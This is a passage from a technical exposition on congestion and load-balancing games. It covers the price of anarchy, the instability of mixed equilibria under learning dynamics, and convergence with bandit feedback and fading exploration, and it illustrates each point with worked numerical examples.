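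In a pure equilibrium, the worst load is the load faced by the tasks on the busiest machine, so the same limit applies to it. In a mixed equilibrium, the worst load can exceed this limit on average. When ten equal tasks choose at random among ten machines, each task's expected load is 1.9, exactly the limit, but the busiest machine has an average load of 2.75. No task's expected load is that high because different tasks land on the busiest machine in different rounds.

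Machines of different speeds raise the ratio further. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou give a two-machine example that reaches the golden ratio, about 1.618. Czumaj and Vöcking (2002) prove in *Tight bounds for worst-case equilibria* that the price of anarchy for $m$ machines is of order $\log m/\log\log\log m$.

On identical machines, the equilibrium in which every task uses every machine does not always have the highest expected maximum load. Other researchers had conjectured that it did, and some methods of estimating the price of anarchy relied on this. Fischer and Vöcking's *On the Structure and Complexity of Worst-Case Equilibria* gives a counterexample with tasks of different sizes.

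If the system's cost is instead the sum of all players' costs, random choice among equal tasks that divide evenly gives a total cost of $1+(m-1)/n$ times the optimum. This ratio is 1.9 for ten tasks on ten machines but 1.009 for a thousand tasks on ten machines. Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2007) prove in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* that the ratio approaches 1 whenever tasks far outnumber machines and the machines' speeds are not too different. Their result requires only that each player's average regret per round tends to zero, so it covers both mixed equilibria and play that never settles.

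For the worst load, however, they show that no-regret play can be worse than any equilibrium by a factor of at least order $\sqrt{m}$. This can happen, for example, when 100 tasks on 100 machines form ten groups of ten that take turns crowding onto a single machine. In each round, the other 90 tasks take a machine each, and the whole pattern shifts along the machines over time.

Each task's machine then has a load of 10 in one round out of ten and 1 in the others, an average of 1.9. The average would have been 1.99 if the task had stayed on any fixed machine, so no task has positive regret. The highest load is still 10 in every round, compared with about 4 under independent random choice.

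Piliouras and colleagues argue that the price of anarchy is also a fragile measure. The standard bound for total cost is 2.5 in congestion games whose costs are straight-line functions of the load. If ten tasks all use one of two machines, their total cost is 100 against an optimum of 50, which is within the bound. But each task has a cost of 10, whereas choosing a machine by coin flip would have guaranteed it an expected cost of at most 5.5.

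The 2.5 bound also assumes that the cost line is not negative at a load of zero. Without that assumption, mixed equilibria can be arbitrarily bad even when pure ones are optimal. In one of their examples, two players share two identical resources, and a player's cost is $\epsilon^2$ alone and $\epsilon$ when sharing, with $\epsilon$ below one half. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the mixed equilibrium has 50.5 times the cost of a pure one, and the ratio grows without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Such costs can be realistic. For example, a machine that takes one second per task and needs a second of setup between tasks has a cost of $2x-1$ at load $x$.

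### A comparison with hostile opponents

Piliouras and colleagues also compare the mixed equilibrium with a game in which the $n-1$ other players try to make one player's cost as high as possible. Each opponent picks its own probabilities and randomises independently. The player knows these probabilities and chooses the machine with the lowest expected cost. They prove that if the machines are identical and their cost is the load raised to a power $d \ge 1$, the highest cost the opponents can force on the player equals the player's cost at the fully mixed equilibrium.

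In the proof, the expected numbers of opponents on the $m$ machines add up to $n-1$, so at least one machine has at most $(n-1)/m$ opponents in expectation. If cost equals load, the player can choose that machine and have an expected cost of at most $1+(n-1)/m$, which is the expected cost in the mixed equilibrium.

When $d$ is above 1, variation in the load also raises the expected cost, so the opponents want loads to be as variable as possible. A 1956 theorem of Wassily Hoeffding implies that, if opponents choose independently and the expected number on a machine is fixed, the expected cost is highest when they all choose that machine with the same probability. The opponents therefore raise the expected cost most when each of them picks each machine with probability $1/m$, as in the mixed equilibrium.

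If ten tasks each choose one of ten machines uniformly at random, each has an expected cost of 1.9 when cost equals load, or 4.42 when it is the square of the load. In the balanced assignment, with one task per machine, each has a cost of 1 in both cases. Although the tasks all want to avoid one another, they do no better in the mixed equilibrium than they would against opponents trying to hurt them.

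The equivalence depends on the opponents acting independently. If they could coordinate, all nine might pick the same machine at random, and with squared costs the player's expected cost would be 10.9. When cost equals load, coordination doesn't raise the player's expected cost, which is still 1.9.

### Objections from engineering, and steady averages

Engineers use games like this one to design systems in which many devices act without central control. In *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games*, Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017) explain that algorithms that lead to pure equilibria are often preferred because mixed equilibria have random outcomes, their expected payoffs are worse than they could be, and their physical meaning is not always clear. They also prove that when players continuously shift towards their best responses, they reach a pure equilibrium from almost every starting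 point in almost every potential game.

For ten tasks on ten machines, all three objections apply. Each machine is empty in 35% of rounds, has one task in 39% and has two or more in 26%, so its operator cannot plan for a steady load. The average cost is 90% higher than it needs to be. And a task runs on only one machine at a time, so we cannot tell where it is from knowing that it has a one-tenth probability of being on each machine.

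A task also has no reason to keep to these probabilities, since its expected load would still be 1.9 if it always picked machine 3. The other tasks would then expect a load of 2.8 on machine 3 and 1.8 elsewhere, so they would have a reason to avoid machine 3 and abandon these probabilities too.

One reply is that individual randomness may not matter in a large system, because the average over many players can be steady. A mixed strategy then has a clear physical meaning, as the share of a large population that uses each machine. This works when the load on a machine varies little relative to its average. The load is the sum of $n$ independent choices, each of which adds 1 with probability $1/m$, so its variance is $\frac{n}{m}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{(m-1)/n}$ times the average load.

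| Tasks on ten machines | Balanced cost | Expected cost under random choice | Standard deviation of a machine's load | Average number of tasks that move each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 9 |
| 100 | 10 | 10.9 | 3 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100.9 | 9.5 | 900 |

The steadiness of each machine's load thus depends on the number of tasks per machine, not on the total. Each machine's load is no steadier with a million tasks on a million machines than with ten tasks on ten. On ten machines, it takes 900 tasks to bring the standard deviation of each machine's load down to 10% of the average.

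Even with 1,000 tasks, the loads vary. The busiest of the ten machines holds about 115 tasks on average, and a machine with room for 110 would exceed its limit in more than one round in eight. The reply is therefore convincing if average delay matters, but less so if machines have hard limits. It also doesn't address the movement of tasks, since 90% of them still change machine every round, and any loss from switching adds to the losses above.

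The variance formula also assumes that the tasks choose independently. If the 1,000 tasks form 100 groups of ten, and the tasks in each group always choose the same machine, for instance because they run the same software on the same data, the standard deviation rises from 9.5 to 30 and the expected cost from 100.9 to 109. Learning can also correlate choices, as in the large crowds that jump together between two links.

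### Random moves that end in balance

Randomness is useful when tasks need to spread out at the same time. If 1,000 tasks all move to whichever of ten machines is emptiest, each faces a load of 1,000 instead of the 100 it would face if they were spread evenly. Having each task choose at random whether to move can prevent this.

In *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing*, Berenbrink, Friedetzky and colleagues analyse a rule of this kind. In every round, each task picks one machine at random and compares its load, $X_j$, with the load on the task's current machine, $X_i$. If the other machine is less loaded, the task moves there with probability $1 - X_j/X_i$, so it is more likely to move when the other machine is much emptier than when the gain is small. Each task needs to know only the number of machines and these two loads.

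If tasks always moved when they found a lower load, two machines would keep swapping the larger share of the tasks, with a load ratio tending towards 2 to 1. With the probability above, every machine's expected load in the next round is the overall average, whatever the loads are now. For example, if two machines hold 600 and 200 tasks, half of the 600 look at the other machine and two thirds of those move. On average 200 tasks move, so the expected load on both machines is 400. No task has a reason to depart from the rule, because the expected load is the same everywhere.

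A smaller imbalance remains because the number of moves is random, with a standard deviation of about 12 in this example. Each machine is typically about 12 tasks away from 400 after one round and about 3 away after two. Each round reduces the imbalance to roughly its square root, so the expected time to reach approximate balance grows only like $\log\log n$ when the number of tasks is at least the cube of the number of machines.

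Perfect balance takes longer. Berenbrink and colleagues prove that the expected time is at most of order $\log\log n + m^4$ rounds, and that it grows at least in proportion to $m$ when there are many machines. The last step can be slow because few tasks are able to make it. For example, if ten tasks are spread over ten machines with two on one machine, none on another and one on each of the rest, nothing changes until one of the two tasks sharing a machine happens to look at the empty one, which takes between five and six rounds on average.

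These bounds are for a modified rule, under which a task moves only if the other machine has at least two fewer tasks. In a balanced assignment no two loads differ by more than one, so no task moves again. This assignment is a pure equilibrium, and the tasks randomise only until they reach it.

Without this change, a task might move to a machine with exactly one task fewer, which gains it nothing if no other task moves. Such moves can prevent the tasks from settling. With as many tasks as machines, a task alone on its machine moves whenever it looks at an empty one. Several tasks may move to the same empty machine, each leaving its own machine empty. If all tasks start on one machine, the expected time to reach balance then grows exponentially in $\sqrt{m}$.

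Letting tasks move one at a time prevents overshooting. In *Tight Load Balancing via Randomized Local Search*, Berenbrink, Kling and colleagues (2017) study tasks that each act at random moments, on average once per unit of time. When a task acts, it looks at one random machine and moves there if its load would not increase. The expected time to reach perfect balance is of order $\log m + m^2/n$, and this bound is tight. Moves that leave a task's load unchanged do no harm, because no other task moves at the same moment. For a fixed number of machines, the expected time does not grow with the number of tasks, whereas the known bounds for simultaneous moves do.

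## Machines with different speeds: why multiplicative weights settles on pure equilibria

Two equal links can be solved exactly. With more players and machines of different speeds, the equations rarely have a neat solution, but the outcome is usually the same. Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009), in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*, prove that in almost all congestion games, players who use multiplicative weights with small steps converge to a pure equilibrium. The exceptions include some ordinary games, such as three players on two equal links. The players must also know the delay they would have had on each machine if they had joined it.

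### A fast machine and a slow one

Suppose three players share a fast machine A, whose cost equals its load, and a slow machine B, whose cost is twice its load. If two players use A and one uses B, each has a cost of 2. A player who moved from A to B would have a cost of 4, and the player who moved from B to A would have a cost of 3, so this is a strict equilibrium. There are three such equilibria, because any of the three players can be the one on B.

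The game also has four mixed equilibria. In one, every player chooses A with probability 5/6. In the other three, one player always uses A and the other two choose it with probability 2/3. If $q_2$ and $q_3$ are the second and third players' probabilities of choosing A, machine B costs the first player

$$5 - 3(q_2 + q_3)$$

more than A. Under the replicator dynamics, the first player's log-odds of A rise at exactly this rate, and the same holds for the other two players with the labels exchanged.

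| Equilibrium | How many | Expected total cost | Rates at which small deviations grow (+) or shrink (−) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players on A, one on B | 3 | 6 | −2, −2, −1 |
| One player on A, two choosing A with probability 2/3 | 3 | 7.67 | +2/3, −2/3, −1 |
| All three choosing A with probability 5/6 | 1 | 8 | +5/12, +5/12, −5/6 |

In this example, each mixed equilibrium has at least one direction in which deviations grow. The proof of the 2009 theorem shows that this holds more generally.

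### The potential falls until every player is indifferent

When one player shifts probability from a costly machine to a cheaper one, the expected potential changes by exactly the change in that player's expected cost. Under the replicator dynamics all players shift at once, and the potential changes at the sum of their separate rates:

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -\sum_i \sum_k p_{ik}\,(c_{ik} - \bar c_i)^2.$$

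Here $p_{ik}$ is player $i$'s probability of choosing machine $k$, $c_{ik}$ is its expected cost to that player, and $\bar c_i$ is the player's average cost. The inner sum is the variance of the player's cost when choosing machines with these probabilities. If all three players in the example start by choosing each machine with probability one half, B costs each of them 2 more than A, so each variance is 1 and the potential falls at a rate of 3.

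The potential stops falling only when every player is indifferent between all the machines in their own mix, so play cannot cycle and approaches the set of points where this holds. Some of these points are not equilibria, such as the one where all three players are certain to use A. As with two players on the same link, though, play that starts with every machine in use moves away from that point.

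Play can approach a set of resting points without settling on any one of them, because resting points can form a continuous family. For example, four tasks could share four identical machines arranged in a ring, with each task choosing with equal probability between two neighbouring machines and no two tasks using the same pair. Each task then has an expected cost of 1.5 and cannot gain by changing. If task 1 (machines 1 and 2) shifts slightly towards machine 1 and task 3 (machines 3 and 4) shifts equally towards machine 4, all four tasks are still indifferent. In principle, play could drift along such a family for ever. Panageas and Piliouras rule this out when costs are straight-line functions of the load, by showing that once play comes close enough to a limit point, a measure of its distance from that point keeps falling to zero.

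### Why deviations from a mixed equilibrium grow

A player's log-odds change at a rate that depends only on the other players' probabilities, because the cost of a machine to one player depends on who else might be there. Near a point where everyone randomises, small changes in the log-odds therefore follow a linear system whose matrix has only zeros on its diagonal. The sum of the diagonal, the trace, equals the sum of the eigenvalues, which are the rates at which deviations grow or shrink. These rates must add up to zero, as $5/12$, $5/12$ and $-5/6$ do, so if deviations shrink in one direction, they must grow in another.

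In the example, the deviation shrinks when all three players lean equally towards the same machine. But differences between the players grow at rate 5/12, so with a step size of 0.01 they double about every 170 rounds.

When some players don't randomise, the argument applies only to those who do and to the machines they use. In the middle row of the table, the rates for the two randomising players are $+2/3$ and $-2/3$. The remaining rate, $-1$, is for the player who stays on A, whose cost would be 1 higher on B.

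The trace argument leaves open the case where every rate has a real part of zero. In a congestion game the rates are real numbers, because the players' joint motion always runs down the slope of the potential, so in this case they would all be zero. The matrix would then be zero too, which means that a change in one randomising player's mix would not affect how any other randomising player compares the machines in their own mix.

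Kleinberg and colleagues turn this condition into a definition that does not mention dynamics. A Nash equilibrium is weakly stable if, whenever one randomising player fixes on any single choice from their own mix, every other randomising player remains indifferent between the choices in their own mix. Every pure equilibrium is weakly stable, because nobody randomises. The equilibrium at 5/6 is not, because if one player fixes on A, each of the others faces a cost half a unit higher on A than on B, and if that player fixes on B, the cost to the others is 2.5 units higher on B than on A.

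Kleinberg and colleagues prove that play converges to the set of weakly stable equilibria in every congestion game, even when players use different learning rates, as long as all the rates are small enough. Changing a player's rate multiplies that player's row of the matrix by a constant, so the diagonal entries stay zero.

Unstable equilibria still attract some starting points, but very few. In the example, the gap between two players' log-odds of A grows at a rate of 3 times the gap between their probabilities, so the order of the players never changes. The player who starts with the lowest probability of choosing A ends up on B and the other two end up on A, unless there is a tie for the lowest. If all three start equal, their probabilities approach 5/6. If two tie below the third, those two players' probabilities approach 2/3. In the cube of possible probabilities, the three-way ties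 form a line and these two-way ties form a surface, so both have zero volume.

This reasoning is incomplete when the unstable equilibria form a continuous family, as in the ring of four machines. Each equilibrium in the family attracts a set of zero volume, but infinitely many such sets could together fill a region. Panageas and Piliouras rule this out by showing that finitely many neighbourhoods cover the family.

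Their average measure weights each equilibrium by the share of starting points that lead to it, so it ignores the unstable ones. With as many equal tasks as machines, the average worst load is optimal. For equal tasks on machines with linear costs, it is at most 1.5 times the optimum.

### Why random costs leave only pure equilibria

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the costs of each resource are drawn independently at random, then with probability 1 every weakly stable equilibrium is pure. Their proof uses algebraic geometry because two routes in a general congestion game can overlap in complicated ways. When each player chooses one machine and costs strictly increase with load, a short argument is enough.

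Suppose two players randomise and both sometimes use machine A, while the first player also sometimes uses machine B. Weak stability requires the first player to be indifferent between A and B whichever of their machines the second player settles on. But if the second player moves from A to another machine in their mix, the first player's delay on A falls, while their delay on B does not. The first player cannot be indifferent both before and after the move, so two randomising players in a weakly stable equilibrium never share a machine.

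Each randomising player therefore faces only players who stay put. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ others always use machines A and B, indifference requires

$$c_A(n_A + 1) = c_B(n_B + 1),$$

which is an exact tie between the costs of two different machines. There are only finitely many pairs of loads at which a tie could occur. If the costs come from continuous distributions, the probability of a tie is zero.

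### Three players on two equal links

Real systems often have exact ties, because engineers buy identical machines and write costs in round numbers. Suppose three players share two links, and each link's cost equals its load. Two players can stay on separate links while the third chooses between them with any probability, since the third player's cost is 2 on either link. This equilibrium is weakly stable because only one player randomises.

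The players do not need an unusual start to reach it. As before, the order of their probabilities never changes, so from any start with three different probabilities, the player most inclined towards A ends up on A and the player least inclined towards it ends up on B. The player in the middle keeps randomising for ever, with a probability that depends on the start. If the three start at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the middle player's probability stays at 0.5, since the other two always balance each other.

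This randomisation does not raise the total cost, but it makes costs less predictable for the other two players, who each have a cost of 1 in some rounds and 2 in others.

If the cost of link B rises by 1%, the third player has a cost of 2 on A and 2.02 on B. This breaks the tie and removes every equilibrium in which only that player randomises. Two players end up on A and one on B. But because the difference is only 0.02, a player who starts at one half with a step size of 0.01 needs about 23,000 rounds to reach a probability of 99% for A. The theorem concerns the limit and gives no bound on the time needed to approach it. In a nearly tied game, an observer could watch a player randomise for thousands of rounds and see no sign that the randomisation will end.

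Machines with different speeds can also tie. If five players share the fast and slow machines from the first example, with three settled on A and one on B, the fifth has a cost of 4 on either machine, so it can keep randomising between them. Ten tasks on ten identical machines have no such equilibrium. A task can keep randomising only if it is left over once the others have spread evenly, and no task is left over when the tasks divide evenly among the machines.

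### Players who see only posted loads

The 2009 theorem assumes that players know what the delay on each machine would have been had they joined it. In the bulletin board model, players see only the current delay on every machine. Suppose two players are on separate, identical machines. With full information, each learns that switching would have meant a delay of 2 instead of 1, and becomes more likely to stay. The bulletin board shows a delay of 1 on both machines, so neither player learns anything in favour of staying.

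All players see the same posted loads, so those with the same learning rate multiply their odds of A by the same factor in every round. The gap between their log-odds therefore never changes, even when the loads fluctuate randomly. If two players start with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 of choosing A, the full-information dynamics lead the first to A and the second to B. With posted loads, both probabilities fall until they add up to 1, at 0.6 and 0.4, and the players keep colliding in 48% of rounds.

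The trace argument fails here because a player's own choice now raises the posted cost of the machine they use, which makes the diagonal of the matrix negative instead of zero. Near the even split on two equal links, deviations in which both players lean the same way shrink at rate $1$, and differences between the players neither grow nor shrink. With full information, the shared deviations shrink at rate $1/2$ and the differences grow at rate $1/2$.

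According to *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games*, Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos showed in a separate study that if all players start with the same probabilities and use multiplicative weights on posted costs, their shared probabilities converge to a symmetric equilibrium of the nonatomic version of the game, in which each player is too small to affect the load. For the fast and slow machines with three players, this equilibrium puts twice as much load on A as on B, so each player chooses A with probability 2/3 and the expected posted cost is 2 on both machines.

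This is not an equilibrium of the actual three-player game. Each player has an expected cost of about 2.67 but could reduce it to 2.33 by always using A, because the posted cost of A already includes that player's own share of the load. The players cannot tell this from the posted costs. The total cost is 8 per round, the same as at the fully mixed equilibrium and a third more than at a pure one.

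The results are more reassuring when there are many players. *Stability of Nash Equilibria in the Congestion Game under Replicator Dynamics* (Drighes and Bayen, 2014) shows that equilibria attract nearby play when a continuum of players all travel between the same two points. In this setting a probability of 2/3 means that two thirds of the traffic takes a given route, and no individual needs to randomise. *Generalized Mirror Descents* extends convergence on posted costs to nonatomic games in which players differ in their routes, probabilities and learning rates. It covers a family of algorithms that includes gradient descent and bounds the time needed to get close to equilibrium.

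### Volume preservation rules out attracting mixed equilibria in every game

The argument about the trace does not depend on the potential, so part of it applies to any game. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*, extend it to follow the regularised leader, a large class of learning rules. Each player keeps a running total of the payoff each choice would have earned, and uses the probabilities that maximise expected total payoff minus a penalty for concentrating on few choices. A penalty based on entropy gives the continuous version of multiplicative weights. A quadratic penalty gives a rule closer to gradient descent, under which a player can drop a choice completely in finite time.

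In the space whose coordinates are all the players' running totals, the flow has zero divergence, because each player's totals grow at rates that depend only on what the others do. By Liouville's formula, the flow therefore preserves volume, so a region of starting points may stretch and bend but its volume stays the same. On two equal links, a small square around the mixed equilibrium stretches by a factor of $e^{t/2}$ in one direction and shrinks by the same factor in the other, which leaves its area unchanged.

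If a fully mixed equilibrium attracted all nearby play, a region around it would have to shrink towards a single point, which volume preservation forbids. This argument does not rule out convergence to a pure equilibrium, because the running totals move apart without limit as play approaches one. In log-odds, a pure choice is infinitely far away. The interval from 0 to 1 covers probabilities from 0.5 to 0.73, while the interval from 10 to 11 covers a range of only about 0.00003. A region can therefore keep its volume in the space of totals while the corresponding probabilities converge to a pure equilibrium.

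Flokas and colleagues prove that no fully mixed equilibrium of any finite game is asymptotically stable under these rules. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if play that starts near it stays near it and eventually converges to it. They extend the result to equilibria where only some players randomise, or where players use only some of their choices, assuming that the unused choices are strictly worse, as they are in almost all games. Other researchers had already shown that strict equilibria are asymptotically stable, so under this assumption an equilibrium is asymptotically stable exactly when it is strict.

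This shows that players cannot be relied on to reach a mixed equilibrium, but not that they reach a pure one. In matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium, play under the same learning rules circles the mixed equilibrium at a constant distance, suitably measured, even though each player's average frequency of heads approaches one half. A congestion game cannot produce such cycles under the replicator dynamics, because the potential would have to return to an earlier value.

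Lasting randomisation is also compatible with the theorem. In the game of three players on two equal links, no single mixed equilibrium attracts all nearby play, because a slightly different start leaves the middle player with a slightly different probability. The equilibria form a ring of six segments that meet at the pure assignments, and the ring as a whole attracts nearby play. Flokas and colleagues prove that, under entropy-like penalties, every asymptotically stable set contains at least one pure assignment, and this ring contains six. Players can approach the ring from almost every starting point without ever reaching a pure assignment.

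Averages can hide even more complicated motion. Piliouras and colleagues construct games with six players and two choices each in which the replicator dynamics are chaotic while the average probabilities converge to a mixed equilibrium. Regret per round also shrinks quickly, in proportion to one over the elapsed time. The chaos requires the players to start in matching pairs, and in simulations tiny differences between paired players push play towards various cycles. These are not congestion games, so the example does not contradict the 2009 theorem.

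### Best responses reach mixed equilibria quickly or not at all

Players can also learn without any penalty for concentrating. In continuous best-response dynamics, each player's probabilities $x$ move towards the current best reply at the rate $\dot x = \text{BR}(x) - x$. Swenson and colleagues proved that such players reach a pure equilibrium from almost every start in almost every potential game. They could not use the eigenvalue argument because the best reply jumps from one machine to another when a player becomes indifferent, so the dynamics cannot be linearized near a mixed equilibrium.

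The proof shows that near a mixed equilibrium, the potential differs from its equilibrium value by an amount proportional to the square of the distance, but changes at a rate at least proportional to the distance. A path that converges to the equilibrium must therefore reach it in finite time. For example, if two players on equal links both start with a 0.9 probability of choosing A, both move towards B and reach one half after about 0.59 units of time, whereas under the replicator dynamics they approach one half but never reach it. The flow cannot shrink a region with positive volume to a single point in finite time, so the set of starting points that lead to the mixed equilibrium has zero volume.

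Once players reach the mixed equilibrium, they can stay there for any length of time and then leave in either direction, so the equations no longer determine what happens next. Swenson and colleagues show that this happens from almost no starting points. They also prove that play converges exponentially fast from almost every starting point, which settles a conjecture by the economist Christopher Harris.

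A result that holds for almost every potential game could still fail for every resource-selection game, because resource-selection games have measure zero among potential games. With three players and two links, a general potential game can assign a different potential to each of the eight possible assignments. In a resource-selection game, the potential depends only on how many players use A, from zero to three, so it takes at most four values. Swenson and colleagues point out the same problem for games in which all players have identical payoffs, and give a separate proof for that subclass. Kleinberg and colleagues draw random costs for the resources, so their theorem applies directly to resource-selection games.

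### Some of the worst pure equilibria repel players

Learning that avoids mixed equilibria can still lead to bad outcomes, since pure equilibria can be inefficient too. But some of the pure equilibria that researchers use as worst-case examples of selfish play are unstable. Piliouras and colleagues prove this for the standard examples behind the 2.5 bound on the price of anarchy.

One of these examples has three players and six resources, $g_1, g_2, g_3$ and $h_1, h_2, h_3$, each with a cost equal to its load. Player 1 can use either $g_1$ and $h_1$ or the three resources $g_2$, $h_2$ and $h_3$. The other players' options follow the same pattern, with the indices shifted cyclically. If everyone takes the two-resource option, nobody shares anything and each player has a cost of 2. If everyone takes the three-resource option, each has a cost of 5. A player who then switches alone still has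 a cost of 5, because others are already using both of the resources in the two-resource option. Everyone taking three resources is therefore a pure equilibrium with 2.5 times the optimal cost, but only because each player is exactly indifferent to switching.

A player is no longer indifferent once anyone else has some probability of choosing the efficient option. If the other two players choose it with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the wasteful option's expected cost is $2(a+b)$ higher than the efficient one's. Play therefore converges to the efficient equilibrium whenever all players start with some probability on both options. Piliouras and colleagues show that the bad equilibrium maximizes the potential and the good one minimizes it. In this game, the potential is 12 at the bad equilibrium and 6 at the good one.

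Players can nevertheless stay near the bad equilibrium for a long time, because the push away from it is weak at first. With a step size of 0.01, they need roughly 2,500 rounds to leave if each starts with a 1% probability of choosing the efficient option, and roughly 25,000 if each starts with 0.1%.

Lowering the cost of the wasteful option by 0.01, whatever the other players do, turns the bad outcome into a strict equilibrium, which attracts play that starts close enough to it. But if all three players start with the same probability of choosing the efficient option, they end up at the bad equilibrium only when that probability is below 0.25%. Piliouras and colleagues conclude that such equilibria attract a negligible share of starting points even after small changes to the game, so worst-case bounds can be far more pessimistic than the outcomes learning players typically reach.

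## Players who see only their own delays

A driver usually knows only the delay on the road they took, so Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem on multiplicative weights does not apply. Drivers who sometimes try other roads can still estimate the delays on those roads and reach a pure equilibrium. However, the theorems that prove convergence of play do not limit how long it takes, and most theorems that do limit the time allow players to end up randomising.

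### Estimating the delay on a road not taken

A player who takes link A learns nothing about link B in that round. The standard remedy is to divide the observed cost by the probability of the choice, and to enter zero for every resource the player did not choose:

$$\hat c_k = \frac{c_k}{p_k} \ \text{ if the player chose } k, \qquad \hat c_k = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose a player on the two equal links chooses A with probability 0.8, and the rival chooses A with probability 0.3. The true expected delays are 1.3 on A and 1.7 on B. If the player chooses A, the estimate for A is 1.25 if the rival chooses B and 2.5 if the rival also chooses A. If the player chooses B, the estimate for B is 5 if the rival chooses A and 10 if the rival also chooses B. The average estimate for B over all rounds is $0.2 \times (0.3 \times 5 + 0.7 \times 10) = 1.7$, and the same calculation for A gives 1.3.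 Without dividing by the player's probability of choosing the link, the average estimate for B would be too low because the player seldom chooses it.

The observed delay includes the effect of the player's own presence, so on average the estimates correctly give the delay each link would have with the player on it. A fully informed player would use the same information. Drivers who see posted loads on every road lack it, so two of them can keep choosing the same road indefinitely. Drivers who see only their own delays are, on average, pushed onto different links as strongly as fully informed drivers are.

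But a single estimate can be far from the truth. In the example, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.8 for A and 3.6 for B. If the probability of choosing B falls to 1%, one visit to B produces an estimate of 100 or 200. With a learning rate of 0.01, an estimate of 200 lowers the log-odds of B by 2, which cuts its probability from 1% to about 0.14%.

### What constant exploration costs

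Players can limit these jumps by exploring. In each round, a player picks a resource uniformly at random with a small probability $\mu$, and otherwise follows the learned probabilities. With $\mu = 0.1$ and two links, the player picks each link with a probability of at least 5%, so no estimate exceeds 40.

If $\mu$ stays fixed, players keep making mistakes at the same rate. With $\mu = 0.1$, two players who have fully learned to use different links still choose their own link only 95% of the time, so they collide in 9.5% of rounds and have an average cost of 1.095. Either could save 0.045 per round by no longer exploring. Ten tasks that have each learned to use their own machine out of ten have an expected cost of about 1.17, compared with 1 in the balanced assignment and 1.9 under fully random choice. Setting $\mu = 0.01$ reduces the two players' collisions to about 1% of rounds, but raises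 the largest possible estimate to 400.

Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos (2017), in *Learning with Bandit Feedback in Potential Games*, study what happens when all players combine exponential weights with these estimates. They prove that with constant exploration and step sizes proportional to $1/t^\beta$ in round $t$, where $0 < \beta \le 1$, the players' probabilities themselves converge with probability 1 to an approximate equilibrium. The most that any player could gain by deviating from it goes to zero as $\mu$ does. If the limit is pure apart from the exploration, play approaches it almost exponentially fast.

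Play can reach an exact equilibrium only if exploration fades. Cohen and colleagues prove that play then converges to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1, provided that $\beta$ is above 1/2 and exploration fades at a suitable rate relative to the step size. Their proof compares play with the replicator dynamics. The estimates grow without limit as exploration fades, so Cohen and colleagues have to show that the errors still average out.

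Their theorem covers generic potential games, in which small changes to the payoffs neither create nor destroy equilibria. Two players on two equal links form such a game, but four tasks on four identical machines do not, because the mixed equilibria around the ring of machines form a continuous family, and a small change in one machine's speed can remove them. The theorem also does not guarantee that the limit is pure. Cohen and colleagues argue that the limit is pure when players receive noisy estimates of every choice's cost and the noise pushes play in all directions, but they do not extend this conclusion to players who see only their own costs.

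### Step sizes and exploration rates

Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, give conditions for the whole family of follow-the-regularised-leader rules, which includes exponential weights. If $\eta_t$ is the step size and $\mu_t$ the exploration probability in round $t$, they require

$$\sum_t \eta_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \eta_t\,\mu_t < \infty, \qquad \sum_t \frac{\eta_t^2}{\mu_t} < \infty.$$

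The first condition lets the log-odds change by any amount, which players need to approach a pure choice because its log-odds are infinite. The second limits the total distortion from exploration, since the delays players experience while others explore differ slightly from those at the learned probabilities. The third limits the total variance of the noise, because the variance of the estimates can grow in proportion to $1/\mu_t$. Exploration must therefore fade quickly enough to satisfy the second condition but slowly enough to satisfy the third.

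For step sizes proportional to $t^{-a}$ and exploration proportional to $t^{-b}$, with $a$ at most 1, these conditions become $a + b > 1$ and $2a - b > 1$. For example, $a = 3/4$ and $b = 1/3$ satisfy both. If $\mu_t = t^{-1/3}$, a player explores in 10% of rounds around round 1,000 and in 1% around round 1,000,000. By round 1,000,000, the player has explored about 15,000 times. The player never stops exploring, but the share of exploratory rounds goes to zero.

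### Strict equilibria are stable under noise

Under these conditions and with small enough steps, Giannou and colleagues show that in generic games with noisy feedback, an equilibrium is stable exactly when it is strict. Flokas and colleagues reached the same conclusion for feedback without noise. When feedback is noisy, players who start close enough to a stable equilibrium stay close and converge to it with at least any chosen probability below 1, such as 99%. Convergence is never certain because an unlucky run of estimates can always drive the players away.

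Near a strict equilibrium, each player's equilibrium choice has a shorter delay than the alternatives by some margin, so on average learning moves play towards the equilibrium. Noise can undo this only if the accumulated errors grow large. Small steps keep the total variance of these errors small, so they are unlikely ever to carry play out of the region where the margin holds.

Giannou and colleagues find that the same equilibria are stable whether players see the delay of every choice or only of the one they made, though players learn more slowly when they have less information.

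Players who see only their own delays cannot stay at a mixed equilibrium because their estimates are noisy. This is simpler than the reason noise-free players leave, which is that their deviations grow. Suppose two players are exactly at the mixed equilibrium of the two links, with a learning rate of 0.01. If both choose A, each estimates a delay of 4 for A and 0 for B. The log-odds of A then fall by 0.04, and its probability drops from 0.5 to 0.49. At any mixed equilibrium, there is a positive probability that some randomising player gets different estimates for two of the choices in their mix, so play cannot stay closer to the equilibrium than one step.

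On its own, this argument is fairly weak, because it shows that noise moves players off a mixed equilibrium but not that they stay away from it. On two equal links they do stay away, because the learning dynamics near the saddle widen any difference the noise creates between the players.

In the game of three players on two equal links, once two players have settled on separate links, the third has the same expected delay on both. The third player's log-odds therefore wander at random with no average drift. The condition on $\eta_t^2/\mu_t$ keeps the total variance of this wandering finite, so the log-odds settle at some finite value. The third player keeps choosing at random forever, with a probability that depends on luck in the early rounds. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues does not cover this game, because the game is not generic.

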